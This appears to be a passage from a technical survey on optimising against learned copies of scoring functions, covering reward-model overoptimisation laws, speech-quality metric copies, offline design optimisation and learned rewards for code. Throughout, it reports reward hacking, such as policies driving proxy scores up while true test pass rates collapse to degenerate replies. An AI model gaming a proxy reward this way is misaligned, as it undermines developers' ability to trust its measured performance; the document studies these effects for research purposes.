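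The same happens without a KL penalty. If someone keeps only outputs with R̂ above a threshold, the average R returns to its starting value as the threshold rises, provided the errors are independent of R and sufficiently heavy-tailed. If the independent errors are light-tailed and R has no upper bound, the average R grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise found in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error determines whether heavy optimisation is useless or harmful.

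Kwa and colleagues tested whether a real reward model has heavy tails. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 text sequences from a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. Scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in reward, with a KL divergence of over 13 nats. The search found no sign of heavy tails, but it covered too little of the space to rule them out.

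Many copies of programs return the probability of a pass, so they can't score above 1, and a bounded score can't have a heavy tail. Copies trained on pairs have no such limit on their scores. A copy that returns a probability can still have an overrated region if it gives some failing programs a higher probability than the passing ones.

Light tails also offer little protection if the errors depend on R. Kwa and colleagues describe a copy that is exact when R is more than 1 standard deviation from the average, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 when R is closer. The error averages zero at every level of R. But the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive noise, so in the limit of strong optimisation R can't exceed 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur on outputs with low R. R fell to its minimum as R̂ rose,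 and a lighter tail made it fall faster, so whether errors occur on bad outputs can matter more than how extreme they are.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of these curves in 2022. They used their "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, held out a tenth for testing and trained the smaller copies on the rest. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each copy, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

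In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. They described the curves in terms of d = √KL. With R measured from its starting value, the fitted laws are

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-N,

R(d) = d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the copy. They found these forms by trial and error, so a good fit on its own would not mean much. But they settled on the best-of-N law using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still held.

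The laws fit the theory fairly well. For best-of-N, KL is close to ln N − 1, so the term a·d grows at about the same rate as the Gaussian climb. The second term produces the fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to off-distribution outputs. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the copy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

The copies' own scores grew roughly in proportion to d, so the curves imply that the gap under best-of-N has one part proportional to d and another proportional to d², which is the KL divergence itself. Under reinforcement learning, the second part grows as d·ln d, only slightly faster than d. In runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence rose roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d was roughly proportional to the number of steps and drift grew slightly faster than that.

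For best-of-N, the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b), so halving b would double both. Larger copies had later and higher peaks, with a and b changing smoothly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Under reinforcement learning, a stayed almost constant and only b shrank, so a larger copy mostly delayed the fall in the gold score. The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the copy's score and the gold score was nearly the same.

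More training data also helped, though the constants did not follow a simple law. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, copies of every size were barely better than chance, and repeating the data did not change this. On average, 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

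The ground truth in the study, the gold model, was itself a learned network, so it could make errors too. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the copy chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, and the gold score fell to −0.34, as expected. But with 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model and the copies also came from the same family of pretrained networks, so they may share some errors that a fall in the gold score would not reveal. A test suite would share none of these errors, which is another reason not to expect the fitted constants to hold for copies of programs.

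### Accuracy before optimisation

Gao and colleagues suspected that two copies with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. If this were generally true, developers could choose a copy by its held-out accuracy.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a clear exception in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their ground truth was a learned 32-billion-parameter judge of short stories, and their copies were smaller language models that compared two stories. Some copies wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave the verdict immediately. The reasoning copies agreed with the large judge more often on held-out stories at every size tested. But policies trained against the copies that didn't reason first reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

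In one comparison, with copies and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning copy peaked at a rating of 803 and dropped to 501 by the end, while the policy trained with the quick copy peaked at 961. Partly trained reasoning copies could also produce better policies than later, more accurate versions.

The two kinds of copy differed in training method as well as format, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference. It does show that a ranking of copies on fixed data can reverse under optimisation. A reversal makes sense if the fall comes from rare, overrated outputs, because these barely affect held-out accuracy.

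### The 2026 re-examination

Gao and colleagues left open how the amount of training data limits the useful amount of optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes an answer: the achievable gain in R grows as

√( min(ln M, K) ),

where M is the number of pairwise comparisons in the copy's training data and K is the limit on the KL divergence. With a small K, loosening the limit helps. Once K exceeds about ln M, the copy has no more information to offer, and only new data can raise the achievable gain.

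The argument starts from the same picture as the Gaussian derivation. Each possible response has an independent Gaussian R with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes only a fraction p of all responses suitable. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Nothing is known about the others, so the best possible policy picks the best of about 2pM Gaussian draws. Its gain can't exceed

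σ√( 2 ln(1 + 2pM) ).

By a separate argument, a KL limit of K caps the gain at σ√(2K). The paper also constructs a dataset and a copy that come within a constant factor of both limits. The upper bound depends only on how many responses the data cover, so the same bound would hold if a rule had scored each response directly.

In the experiments, the gold model was an existing reward model with 70 billion parameters. The copies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The evaluation used 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each copy, the team found the N at which the gold score peaked and plotted that peak score against M.

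For the smallest copies, a straight line in √(ln M) fitted the peaks with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a line in √M and 0.571 for a line in M. A line in ln M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. The two forms are hard to separate because ln M ranges only from 6.4 to 12.6. Statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the larger copies with noise-free labels, but the safer conclusion is that returns to data are roughly logarithmic. Increasing the data 500-fold raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

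The new law agrees with Gao and colleagues that R first grows as √KL. It also adds a law for the amount of data, which had been missing. The two results conflict somewhat on small datasets, because the new curve starts at 600 comparisons, well inside the range where Gao's copies had learned almost nothing. Stronger pretrained models may explain the difference.

The bigger conflict is over what happens after the peak, where Gao's laws have R falling, eventually below its starting value, while √(min(ln M, K)) levels off. They differ because the theory describes an ideal copy, whose score for each response is the best estimate of R that the data allow. For such a copy, the average R̂ equals the average R under every policy that relies on the same data, so there is no drift. Trained networks are not ideal in this way. The theory also assumes that data on one response give no information about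 the quality of another, but copies are trained in order to generalise from one output to others, and this generalisation is also how they come to overrate outputs they have never seen.

The law therefore predicts how high R can get, but not how quickly it falls afterwards. It implies that K should grow in line with ln M, which for best-of-N means increasing N roughly in proportion to the data. The constant of proportionality has to be measured. In the experiments, the team found each peak by checking the gold score at every N, and developers can do the same only if they can run the rule.

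## What happened when sounds and designs were optimised against copied scoring functions?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues saw the true score rise and then fall when they optimised against copies of a neural network. Speech engineers had reported the same pattern in 2019 with a copy of an ordinary program.

### Quality-Net

Fu and colleagues trained Quality-Net to copy the speech-quality metric PESQ. For the training data, they made 15,000 noisy recordings by adding ten types of noise at five levels to 300 spoken sentences. They also capped how steeply Quality-Net's score could change with its input, because early tests gave better results with the cap.

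The system they wanted to improve was an enhancer, a network that removes noise from speech. It reads a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy a sound has at each frequency and moment, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every cell. Multiplying the cells by these numbers turns down the ones that are mostly noise. Fu and colleagues first trained the enhancer to match clean recordings as closely as possible, measured by squared error. Then they froze Quality-Net and trained the enhancer to minimise the average of

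(1 − R̂)²,

with R̂ scaled so that 1 stands for the highest possible PESQ.

Tuning the speech enhancer with Quality-Net raised its true PESQ score within a few updates, although further training on squared error had stopped helping. On Voice Bank, a public collection of noisy speech, the average rose from 2.529 to 2.713. Intelligibility, measured with a separate program, stayed almost the same. Fifteen listeners compared pairs of clips and significantly preferred the tuned enhancer.

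With more updates, true PESQ began to fall while Quality-Net's predictions kept rising. Fu and colleagues attributed this to the copy's training data, which contained no speech from the updated enhancer. The cap on steepness did not prevent the fall because it only limits how much one small change can raise R̂. The enhancer can make many small changes in a row, and the cap does not make the slope point towards better speech. The gain on Voice Bank therefore depended on stopping in time, which the team could judge by running PESQ itself on validation recordings.

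### MetricGAN keeps training the copy

Later in 2019, most of the same team proposed a remedy, *MetricGAN* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2019), based on the generative adversarial network. In an ordinary network of this kind, one part generates outputs and another, the discriminator, learns to label real examples 1 and generated ones 0. MetricGAN instead labels each generated recording with its PESQ score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the discriminator learns to copy PESQ.

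Write x for a noisy recording, y for the clean original and G(x) for the enhancer's output. The copy trains to minimise

E[ (R̂(y, y) − 1)² + (R̂(G(x), y) − R(G(x), y))² ].

The first term teaches it that a clean recording compared with itself deserves the top score. The second fits it to the true scores of the enhancer's latest outputs. The enhancer then trains to minimise

E[ (R̂(G(x), y) − s)² ],

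where s is the score the developer wants, normally 1. The two networks take turns. After every round of changes to the enhancer, PESQ scores its new outputs and the copy trains on the results. This is refitting, repeated throughout training. The copy only has to be accurate near the enhancer's current outputs, because new scores arrive before the enhancer has moved far.

On one set of noisy recordings, an enhancer trained without a copy reached an average PESQ of 2.033, and MetricGAN reached 2.133. A reinforcement learning method that used PESQ itself instead of a copy reached 2.098, but it needed an already trained enhancer, was very sensitive to its settings and slightly lowered intelligibility. In this comparison, gradients from an up-to-date copy were more useful than exact scores without gradients.

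MetricGAN scored 2.86 on Voice Bank, well above the 2.713 that the enhancer had reached with the frozen Quality-Net. That comparison overstates MetricGAN's advantage because the baselines differed. An enhancer trained on squared error alone scored 2.529 in the Quality-Net experiments, but Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) report 2.71 for one in *MetricGAN+*. Relative to these baselines, training against the frozen copy added 0.18 and training against MetricGAN's refitted copy added 0.15. Refitting may well have prevented the later collapse, but the final scores don't show that it produced a larger gain.

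In the 2021 experiments, the choice of refitting data affected the results. PESQ reached 2.82 when the copy trained only on the latest recordings, 3.02 when it also trained on a random 10% of the enhancer's earlier outputs, and 3.05 with 20%. Using 30% brought no further improvement. But a separate metric for background noise worsened from 3.38 to 3.15 as the share of earlier outputs rose from zero to 20%. The team's explanation for the PESQ gain is that a copy trained only on recent outputs stops predicting PESQ accurately for older ones, which makes its gradient less accurate. Changing how the enhancer computes its mask raised PESQ further, to 3.15.

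The 2019 team also targeted two metrics at once, PESQ and STOI (short-time objective intelligibility, a program that scores how understandable speech is). They gave each metric its own copy and target. In each round, the algorithm found the metric furthest from its target, trained the enhancer against that metric's copy, and then refitted both copies. The enhancer could reach a range of target pairs but had difficulty with extreme ones. The two metrics tend to rise and fall together, so a recording with a very high score on one and a very low score on the other may not exist.

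Setting a low target for a single metric made the enhancer degrade speech. A low STOI target made it remove the voice and leave the noise, while a low PESQ target mostly made the recording noisier. This difference is better evidence than a high correlation that each copy had learned something specific to its metric, because a network that only recognised good recordings would have degraded them in the same way both times.

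### A modern test of the copied metric

Developers of later enhancers combined a MetricGAN-style copy with several ordinary losses instead of relying on it alone. In *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (2026), de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues at the University of Hamburg measured what the copy contributes. They trained SEMamba, a recent enhancer, on Voice Bank twice, once with the copy's loss and once without it. They then tested both versions on matched recordings from Voice Bank and on mismatched ones from a different, more difficult collection.

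| Recordings | Processing | Copy's prediction | True PESQ | R̂ − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | None | 2.45 | 1.97 | +0.48 |
| Matched | Enhancer without copy's loss | 3.26 | 3.35 | −0.09 |
| Matched | Enhancer with copy's loss | 3.34 | 3.42 | −0.08 |
| Mismatched | None | 1.61 | 1.24 | +0.37 |
| Mismatched | Enhancer without copy's loss | 1.78 | 2.21 | −0.43 |
| Mismatched | Enhancer with copy's loss | 1.75 | 2.16 | −0.41 |

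Adding the copy's loss raised true PESQ slightly on matched recordings and lowered it slightly on mismatched ones. Both differences were statistically significant across recordings. But the comparison used only one trained network of each kind, so a difference of 0.05 could also come from chance variation between training runs.

The copy was much less accurate on the mismatched recordings, where enhancement without the copy's loss raised true PESQ by 0.97 but the copy's prediction by only 0.17. This differs from what happened to Quality-Net, because the copy underrated the enhanced speech, and by almost the same amount whether or not the enhancer had trained against it. The error came from unfamiliar recordings, and there was no sign that optimisation had increased it. Constant refitting may have prevented an increase, or the ordinary losses may have constrained the enhancer.

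The Hamburg team suggests that the copy generalised poorly because Voice Bank is small and covers a limited range of noise levels. The copy is used only during training, so its errors on mismatched recordings cannot have directly lowered the enhancer's scores there. More likely, training against the copy fitted the enhancer more closely to Voice Bank.

Twelve audio experts then listened to pairs of clips and chose the better one. Overall they preferred the SEMamba trained without the copy's loss (p = 0.030). Their preference was clearer on mismatched recordings than on matched ones, where the two versions were close. The version without the copy's loss also scored higher on true PESQ for mismatched recordings.

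A second experiment, which involved no learned copy, showed flaws in PESQ itself. The team tested three versions of another enhancer, SB-SGMSE+, whose developers had included a hand-written, differentiable version of PESQ in the loss with zero, medium or high weight. True PESQ on matched recordings was 2.91, 3.56 and 3.73 respectively, and it rose in the same order on mismatched ones. The listeners ranked the three versions in the opposite order, with the high-weight version far behind. Composite metrics that papers often report alongside PESQ did not give a reliable warning, since PESQ accounts for most of their variance. A perfect copy of PESQ would have led to the same result, because the gap was between PESQ and the listeners (the R − W term above).

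### Looking for a better design without new measurements

Speech engineers can run PESQ as often as they like, but someone designing a protein or a robot may have only a list of past designs and their measured scores, because measuring a new design means making it. Offline model-based optimisation is the task of finding a better design from such a list without new measurements. The usual method is to train a network on the list as a copy of the real scoring function, then search for designs that the network scores highly. This copy is called a surrogate.

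The simplest search, known as naive gradient ascent, starts from the best designs in the data and follows the copy's gradient.

Suppose every robot in the data has left and right legs of the same length. The data then contain no information about lopsided robots, but the network still scores them, and R̂ will usually rise as one particular leg gets longer than the other. Gradient ascent then makes the legs increasingly unequal, and after a few hundred updates the robot can't walk. A real design might have 60 dimensions, with many combinations of them that never vary in the data.

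Keeping the search within the data would prevent this, but it would also rule out most improvements. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the function −x² − y², whose highest value is at x = y = 0. If some designs in the data have a good x and others have a good y, a copy can learn to combine them into a design better than any it was trained on. The search therefore has to leave the data, but only in directions where the copy generalises correctly.

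### Making the copy pessimistic

Conservative objective models, or COMs, deal with this by changing how the copy is trained. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, add a penalty to the usual squared error:

½ E_data[(R̂(x) − R(x))²] + α ( E_μ[R̂(x)] − E_data[R̂(x)] ).

Here μ is the set of designs that gradient ascent reaches when it starts from the data and increases the current copy's score. The penalty lowers the copy's scores for those designs and raises its scores for the designs in the data.

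Each training step begins with a design from the data and takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the copy. The algorithm then adjusts the copy's weights to reduce the loss, which includes a penalty that lowers the copy's score for the resulting design. On the next pass, the ascent may end at a different design, and the penalty then applies to that one. After training, the final search also takes 50 steps, starting from the best design in the data, so it should stay in the region where the penalty was applied.

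If α is too small, the copy still overrates designs far from the data, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the data. The algorithm adjusts α so that the average score at the end of the climb exceeds the average on the data by no more than a limit τ. With scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the team used τ = 0.5 for all continuous designs and τ = 2 for all discrete ones.

They also proved, under assumptions about how smoothly the true score and the copy vary, that a large enough α keeps the copy's average score at the end of the climb no higher than the true average. Choosing α through τ does not ensure that α is large enough for the theorem to apply. Even when it applies, the theorem rules out overrating only on average and does not guarantee a good design. The method can also underrate designs, but this usually harms optimisation far less than overrating does.

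Across seven tasks, COMs had an average normalised score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for naive gradient ascent. The next best method, gradient ascent on the average of several copies, scored 0.852. When the team plotted the true score during the search, naive ascent did well for a number of steps and then got worse, while COMs held steady. Without new measurements, a developer can't know when to stop the naive search.

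### Which of these scores are exact?

Design-Bench is the standard collection of such tasks. On six of its eight tasks, a simulator, a training run or a complete table of measurements gives the true score of any new design. The other two score designs with a learned copy, a random forest (a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees) fitted to real measurements.

Each method proposes 128 designs, and the benchmark reports the best true score among them. A score of 1 matches the score of the best design in a larger dataset that the method never receives, so scores above 1 are possible. The table gives averages over eight runs.

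| Task | Source of the final score | Best in data | Naive ascent | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot body | Simulator | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty robot body | Simulator | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |
| Hopper robot controller | Simulator | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 |
| Image classifier design | Training run | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
| DNA, 8 letters | Complete table | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
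| DNA, 10 letters | Complete table | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.730 |
| Superconductor | Random forest | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
| Drug molecule | Random forest | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 |

Naive ascent failed most clearly on Ant when designs were scored by an exact rule. The search started from the 128 best designs in the data, one of which scored 0.565. After 200 steps, the best of the 128 scored 0.293. The loss was small for D'Kitty, although a slight change to one leg angle can ruin that robot's performance.

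On the 8-letter DNA task, naive ascent did as well as COMs. The training data for that task contain about half of all possible sequences, so the search has little room to move far from them. With 10 letters, the data cover only about 5% of possible sequences, and COMs scored higher on average, though its results varied widely between runs.

Reporting the best of 128 designs is generous, since a developer would have to measure all 128 to find it. The COMs experiments also report the median design. By that measure, pessimistic training greatly reduced the damage, but a typical design still scored below the best one already in the data. On Ant, the median was 0.519 with COMs and 0.134 with naive ascent, compared with 0.565 for the best design in the data. On Hopper, the COMs median was 0.375, compared with 1.0.

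The two random-forest tasks are harder to interpret. The superconductor forest was trained on more data than the optimisers receive, and its predictions have a rank correlation of 0.92 with held-out measurements. Trabucco and colleagues accept that such scoring functions may not always be accurate, but keep them because testing real materials would make the benchmark impractical. A random forest's prediction is an average of scores from its training data, so even a chemical formula that nobody could make gets an ordinary-looking score. Naive ascent beat COMs on superconductors, but no one can tell from these scores whether it found better materials or designs that both its own model and the forest overrate. Three of the seven tasks in the original COMs comparison also used learned scoring functions.

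### Does a copy's test error predict the quality of the design?

A developer who can't measure new designs would like to choose between copies by their error on held-out data. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, tested this approach on five Design-Bench tasks. For each task they trained 40 copies, using five methods with eight random seeds each. They measured each copy's squared error on high-scoring designs kept out of training, which is a harder test than ordinary held-out data. Then they ran a search against each copy and compared the copies' ranking by error with their ranking by the true score of the final design.

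The rank correlations were 0.16 for Ant, 0.24 for D'Kitty, −0.12 for superconductors, −0.24 for 8-letter DNA and −0.57 for 10-letter DNA. A positive number means that copies with lower error tended to produce better designs, but on three of the five tasks they tended to produce worse ones.

An optimiser only needs the copy to rank designs correctly, so Tan and colleagues also tried a measure of ranking. For every k, they calculated the share of the true top k designs that were also in the copy's top k, then averaged these shares. This measure predicted the final design better on all five tasks, with correlations of about 0.5 on D'Kitty and 8-letter DNA. On superconductors and 10-letter DNA, the correlation was still close to zero.

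Researchers later trained copies of the scoring functions with losses that reward correct ordering. Their full method scored 0.949 on Ant, compared with 0.273 for naive ascent in the same experiments. The ranking loss can't explain most of that improvement, because adding it to naive ascent raised the score only to 0.280. The full method also builds its training examples differently and rescales the copy's output before the search.

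Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, offer a theory of why ranking fails. They define ranking error as the probability that a copy places a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one. Their upper bound on this error includes the ranking error on the training data and a term that grows with the average distance between the nearly optimal designs and the data. They conclude that when this distance is large, no offline method can avoid overrating. The bound doesn't prove this, because the actual error may be far below it. Their experiment gives more direct support for the role of distance. They trained copies on the worst 60% of points from a two-dimensional test function, and ranking error grew with distance from the data under all three training methods.

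Their own method trains mostly on pairs of designs, one from the top fifth of the data and one from the rest. It had the best average rank of seven recent methods on Design-Bench, but its Ant score of 0.941 was about the same as COMs had reached several years before.

The errors that optimisers exploit can be concentrated in a small part of the design space. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) describes a search for better power modules, the packages that hold high-power electronic switches. The search used a learned copy of a physical simulation, which served as the rule, and the optimisers exploited the copy's errors at the edges of the design space. The copy's three largest test errors in predicting mechanical stress in a ceramic layer, from 6.4 to 11.8 megapascals, were all for designs with thin ceramic and thick copper on both faces. The training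 data contained only one such design. The simulation also had errors, since changing the grid on which it computes stress changed the result by up to 16% for some designs. Part of the apparent gap between the copy and the simulation may therefore be numerical error in the simulation.

Test error can also mislead when nobody is searching for a high score. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) put copies inside a running simulation, where each prediction affects the next input. One copy had an average error of 0.150 on a shared test set and another had 0.023, but the less accurate one kept the simulation going longer, with a median survival of 75 against 21. The two came from different families of models, and within a family, neither lower nor higher error was a useful predictor of longer survival. Lower error had seemed to predict longer survival in an earlier comparison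 only because each copy had its own test set, and one of these consisted of easy cases that the copy had trained on.

The largest of these studies found that test error sometimes indicates how good a copy's top-scoring candidate is. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, fitted 432 copies on three tasks where every candidate's true score was known. Two tasks involved choosing settings for a small machine-learning model, and the third involved choosing among 15,625 neural network designs. For each copy, they took the candidate it scored highest out of 100 and recorded the regret, which is how far that candidate's true score fell below the best true score in the 100. The rank correlation between regret and the copy's R² on the candidate pool was between 0.59 and 0.80 on the first two tasks, but only 0.33 to 0.38 on the neural network designs.

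Even the rate at which a copy overrated random candidates did not always show whether it was safe to optimise against. Ma and Zhao fitted two linear models by the same method. One overrated 24.7% of random candidates by more than a set tolerance, and the other overrated 25.2%. When each model was used to pick the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, the first model's pick was never overrated by more than the tolerance, while the second model's always was.

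A test that imitates the search gave better predictions. It takes the candidate that the copy scores highest in a pool, draws one more at random, and uses true scores to check whether the new candidate is clearly better. With 120 repetitions, the results had a rank correlation with regret of 0.80 to 0.94 across the three tasks. Some of this agreement is built in, because the test closely resembles the selection it predicts. Each repetition also requires two evaluations by the rule. A developer who copied a slow program can usually run it a few hundred times, but in offline optimisation no further runs are available.

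## What happens when a reward model replaces running the tests on code?

Code is a good place to study how well a learned reward model replaces a verifier, because developers can usually still run the tests on some outputs. The results so far seem to conflict. In 2024, DeepSeek-AI reported in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* that a reward model trained on test results was a clearly better training signal than the raw results, judged on in-house sets of LeetCode problems (short interview-style exercises). But in a 2026 experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar, a policy trained against such a reward model ended up failing nearly every test.

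### Best-of-N on toy programs

Reddy M and Karmakar began with programs of up to six instructions that act on one integer. The instructions are add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. For each of 60 tasks, they drew a hidden four-instruction target program and ran it on eight inputs. The rule runs a candidate on the same inputs and returns the fraction of its outputs that match the target's. The copy is a ridge regression fitted to 1,000 random programs per task. It uses only the program's length and the counts of each instruction and each adjacent pair of instructions.

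A random program scores 0.079 on average. When the rule picked the best of N random programs, R rose steadily and reached 0.831 at N = 2,048. When the copy picked, R̂ kept rising, but R peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.104 at N = 2,048, little better than choosing at random. The copy's choices were worse than the rule's long before that peak. They scored 64% as high at N = 16 and 31% as high at N = 512.

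A linear copy adds a fixed amount for every instruction and pair, so it gives its top score to a program with as many favoured pairs as possible, whatever that program computes. A pool of 16 rarely contains such a program, but a pool of 2,048 is much more likely to, because there are only about 50,000 possible programs. This probably explains the fall.

The same copy did no better against a search that tried 16 small edits at each step and kept the best. The search reached an R of 0.869 after 250 steps when it was guided by the rule. With a frozen copy as the guide, it reached the copy's maximum score within about 15 steps and stayed there, with R at 0.178.

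The pair then wrote down their predictions and repeated the work in a larger domain, with ten instructions and about 10 billion possible programs. They compared a weak copy of the rule, again a ridge regression, with a strong copy made of gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees). The strong copy also used the position of each instruction. On held-out programs, the weak copy's correlation with the rule was about 0.50 and the strong copy's was about 0.77.

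The weak copy levelled off, although they had predicted that it would collapse here too. Its R was 0.191 at N = 256 and 0.184 at N = 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. With the strong copy, R reached 0.357 at N = 4,096 and was still rising. Both fell further behind the rule as N grew, and at N = 4,096 the weak copy achieved 32% of the rule's score and the strong copy 59%. So a copy can waste most of the extra candidates without ever making the result worse.

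A reward model that did not collapse in best-of-N could still be misled by a stronger search. In the same large domain, three kinds of step-by-step search ended on programs that a frozen copy overrated by 0.26 to 0.28.

These experiments used a separate copy for each task, but a reward model for a coding assistant has to score answers to problems it has never seen. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this on MBPP, a public set of 974 short Python problems with unit tests, by training copies on half of the problems and using them on the other half. With 256 candidates to choose from, the simpler copy's choices scored only 1.6% as high as the rule's. The gradient-boosted copy's choices scored 5.2% as high, although that kind of model had done well on toy programs.

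### Reinforcement learning against a frozen copy

Their last experiment used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on MBPP for 400 steps, with a small KL penalty. The reward model was their ridge regression on features of the code. They fitted it once, to programs written by the untrained policy, and then froze it. A parallel run used the real tests as the reward and was otherwise identical.

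In the run against the frozen copy, R̂ rose from 0.442 to 0.615. R rose at first, averaging 0.617 over its best stretch, then collapsed to 0.063 over the last 25 steps. By then the policy was giving degenerate replies of about 17 tokens. The collapse was not visible in R̂, which finished higher than in any other run. R ended at 0.460 in the run on real tests and at 0.397 in a run that periodically refitted the copy on real results.

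Reddy M and Karmakar describe the fall from 0.617 to 0.063 as a 90% loss of real capability. But R also fell in the run on real tests, from a best stretch of 0.687 to 0.460, even though that run used no copy. The best stretch of a noisy curve is partly luck. Reddy M and Karmakar rejected a test for decline in the large toy domain for this reason, because comparing the last of 13 noisy points with the highest one finds a decline even in a curve that only rises. One of their criteria for the MBPP run, that the final R be at least 0.03 below the peak, has the same weakness, and the run on real tests also meets it. Comparing the final values of the two runs, 0.063 and 0.460, is fairer and still shows a loss of 86%.

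The result comes from a single random seed, a small policy and a deliberately simple copy, so that overoptimisation would show up on one ordinary computer. The experiment shows that GRPO can wreck a policy trained against a learned copy of unit tests, but it is a poor guide to how soon this would happen if the copy were a large language model.

### Two copies that select equally well

Shum and colleagues trained a reward model, SWE-RM, to predict whether a coding agent's fix would pass the tests. The model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. It takes the full record of the agent's attempt to fix a problem in a real software project, up to 256,000 tokens of commands, results and edits, along with the final patch (the set of changes to the code). The team labeled attempts by running tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed.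 They collected over 400,000 attempts, mostly from two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, and about 100,000 were usable.

SWE-RM is good at choosing among a model's attempts at a task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real tasks that people have checked, the smaller Qwen3-Coder model solved 51.6% with a single attempt and 62.0% when SWE-RM chose among 32 attempts. The larger model's score rose from 67.0% to 74.6%.

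Before building the full-scale verifier, the team trained two smaller versions, verifier A and verifier B. Using A to select solutions raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 points, and using B raised it by 4.5, so the two performed almost equally well at selection. But when the team used each as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy trained against A improved smoothly, while the one trained against B was unstable and eventually collapsed.

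Best-of-N depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score in the group. Suppose a policy makes five attempts at a task. Three pass the tests, and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The other two fail, and it scores them 0.8 and 0.7. Best-of-5 picks a correct attempt. GRPO compares each score with the average, 0.54, so it makes both failures more likely and two of the three correct attempts less likely.

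### AUC and calibration error

Shum and colleagues propose two further measurements to catch this. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen passing attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one:

AUC = P( R̂(pass) > R̂(fail) ).

A reward model that copies the tests perfectly has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. In the example with five attempts, the model correctly orders only two of the six pairs of one passing and one failing attempt, so its AUC is 0.33 even though its top choice is correct.

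Expected calibration error, or ECE, checks whether the scores work as probabilities. The team sorts attempts into ten bins by score and computes

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · | pass rate in bin m − average score in bin m |,

where nₘ is the number of attempts in bin m and n is the total. If attempts scoring about 0.9 pass only 60% of the time, their bin has a gap of 0.3. A perfectly calibrated copy has an ECE of 0.

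Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. On eight sample tasks, A mostly gave high scores to attempts that passed and low scores to those that failed, while B's scores for the two groups overlapped.

The case for AUC is fairly strong, because a copy that often ranks failures above successes will often push the policy the wrong way. But the team computed it over attempts at all tasks together, and group-based training only compares attempts at the same task. For example, a copy might score a pass 0.9 and a failure 0.8 on an easy task, and a pass 0.3 and a failure 0.2 on a hard one. It ranks the pass above the failure within each task, which is all that matters for training, yet its pooled AUC is only 0.75 because the failure on the easy task outscores the pass on the hard one.

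The case for calibration is weaker. If half of all attempts pass, a copy that scores every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the policy learns nothing from it. So Shum and colleagues can't be right in general that a perfectly calibrated copy gives the same expected update as the true results. Poor calibration can also be harmless. If every pass scores 0.65 and every failure 0.55, with equal numbers of each, the ECE is very poor, at 0.45. But the training algorithm rescales the scores within each group, which produces exactly the same signal as the tests. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rely on part of this argument in *Before the Rollout Ends* for their own reward, which scores unfinished attempts. Adding a constant to every score in a group doesn't change the rescaled scores, so their scores do not have to be calibrated across tasks.

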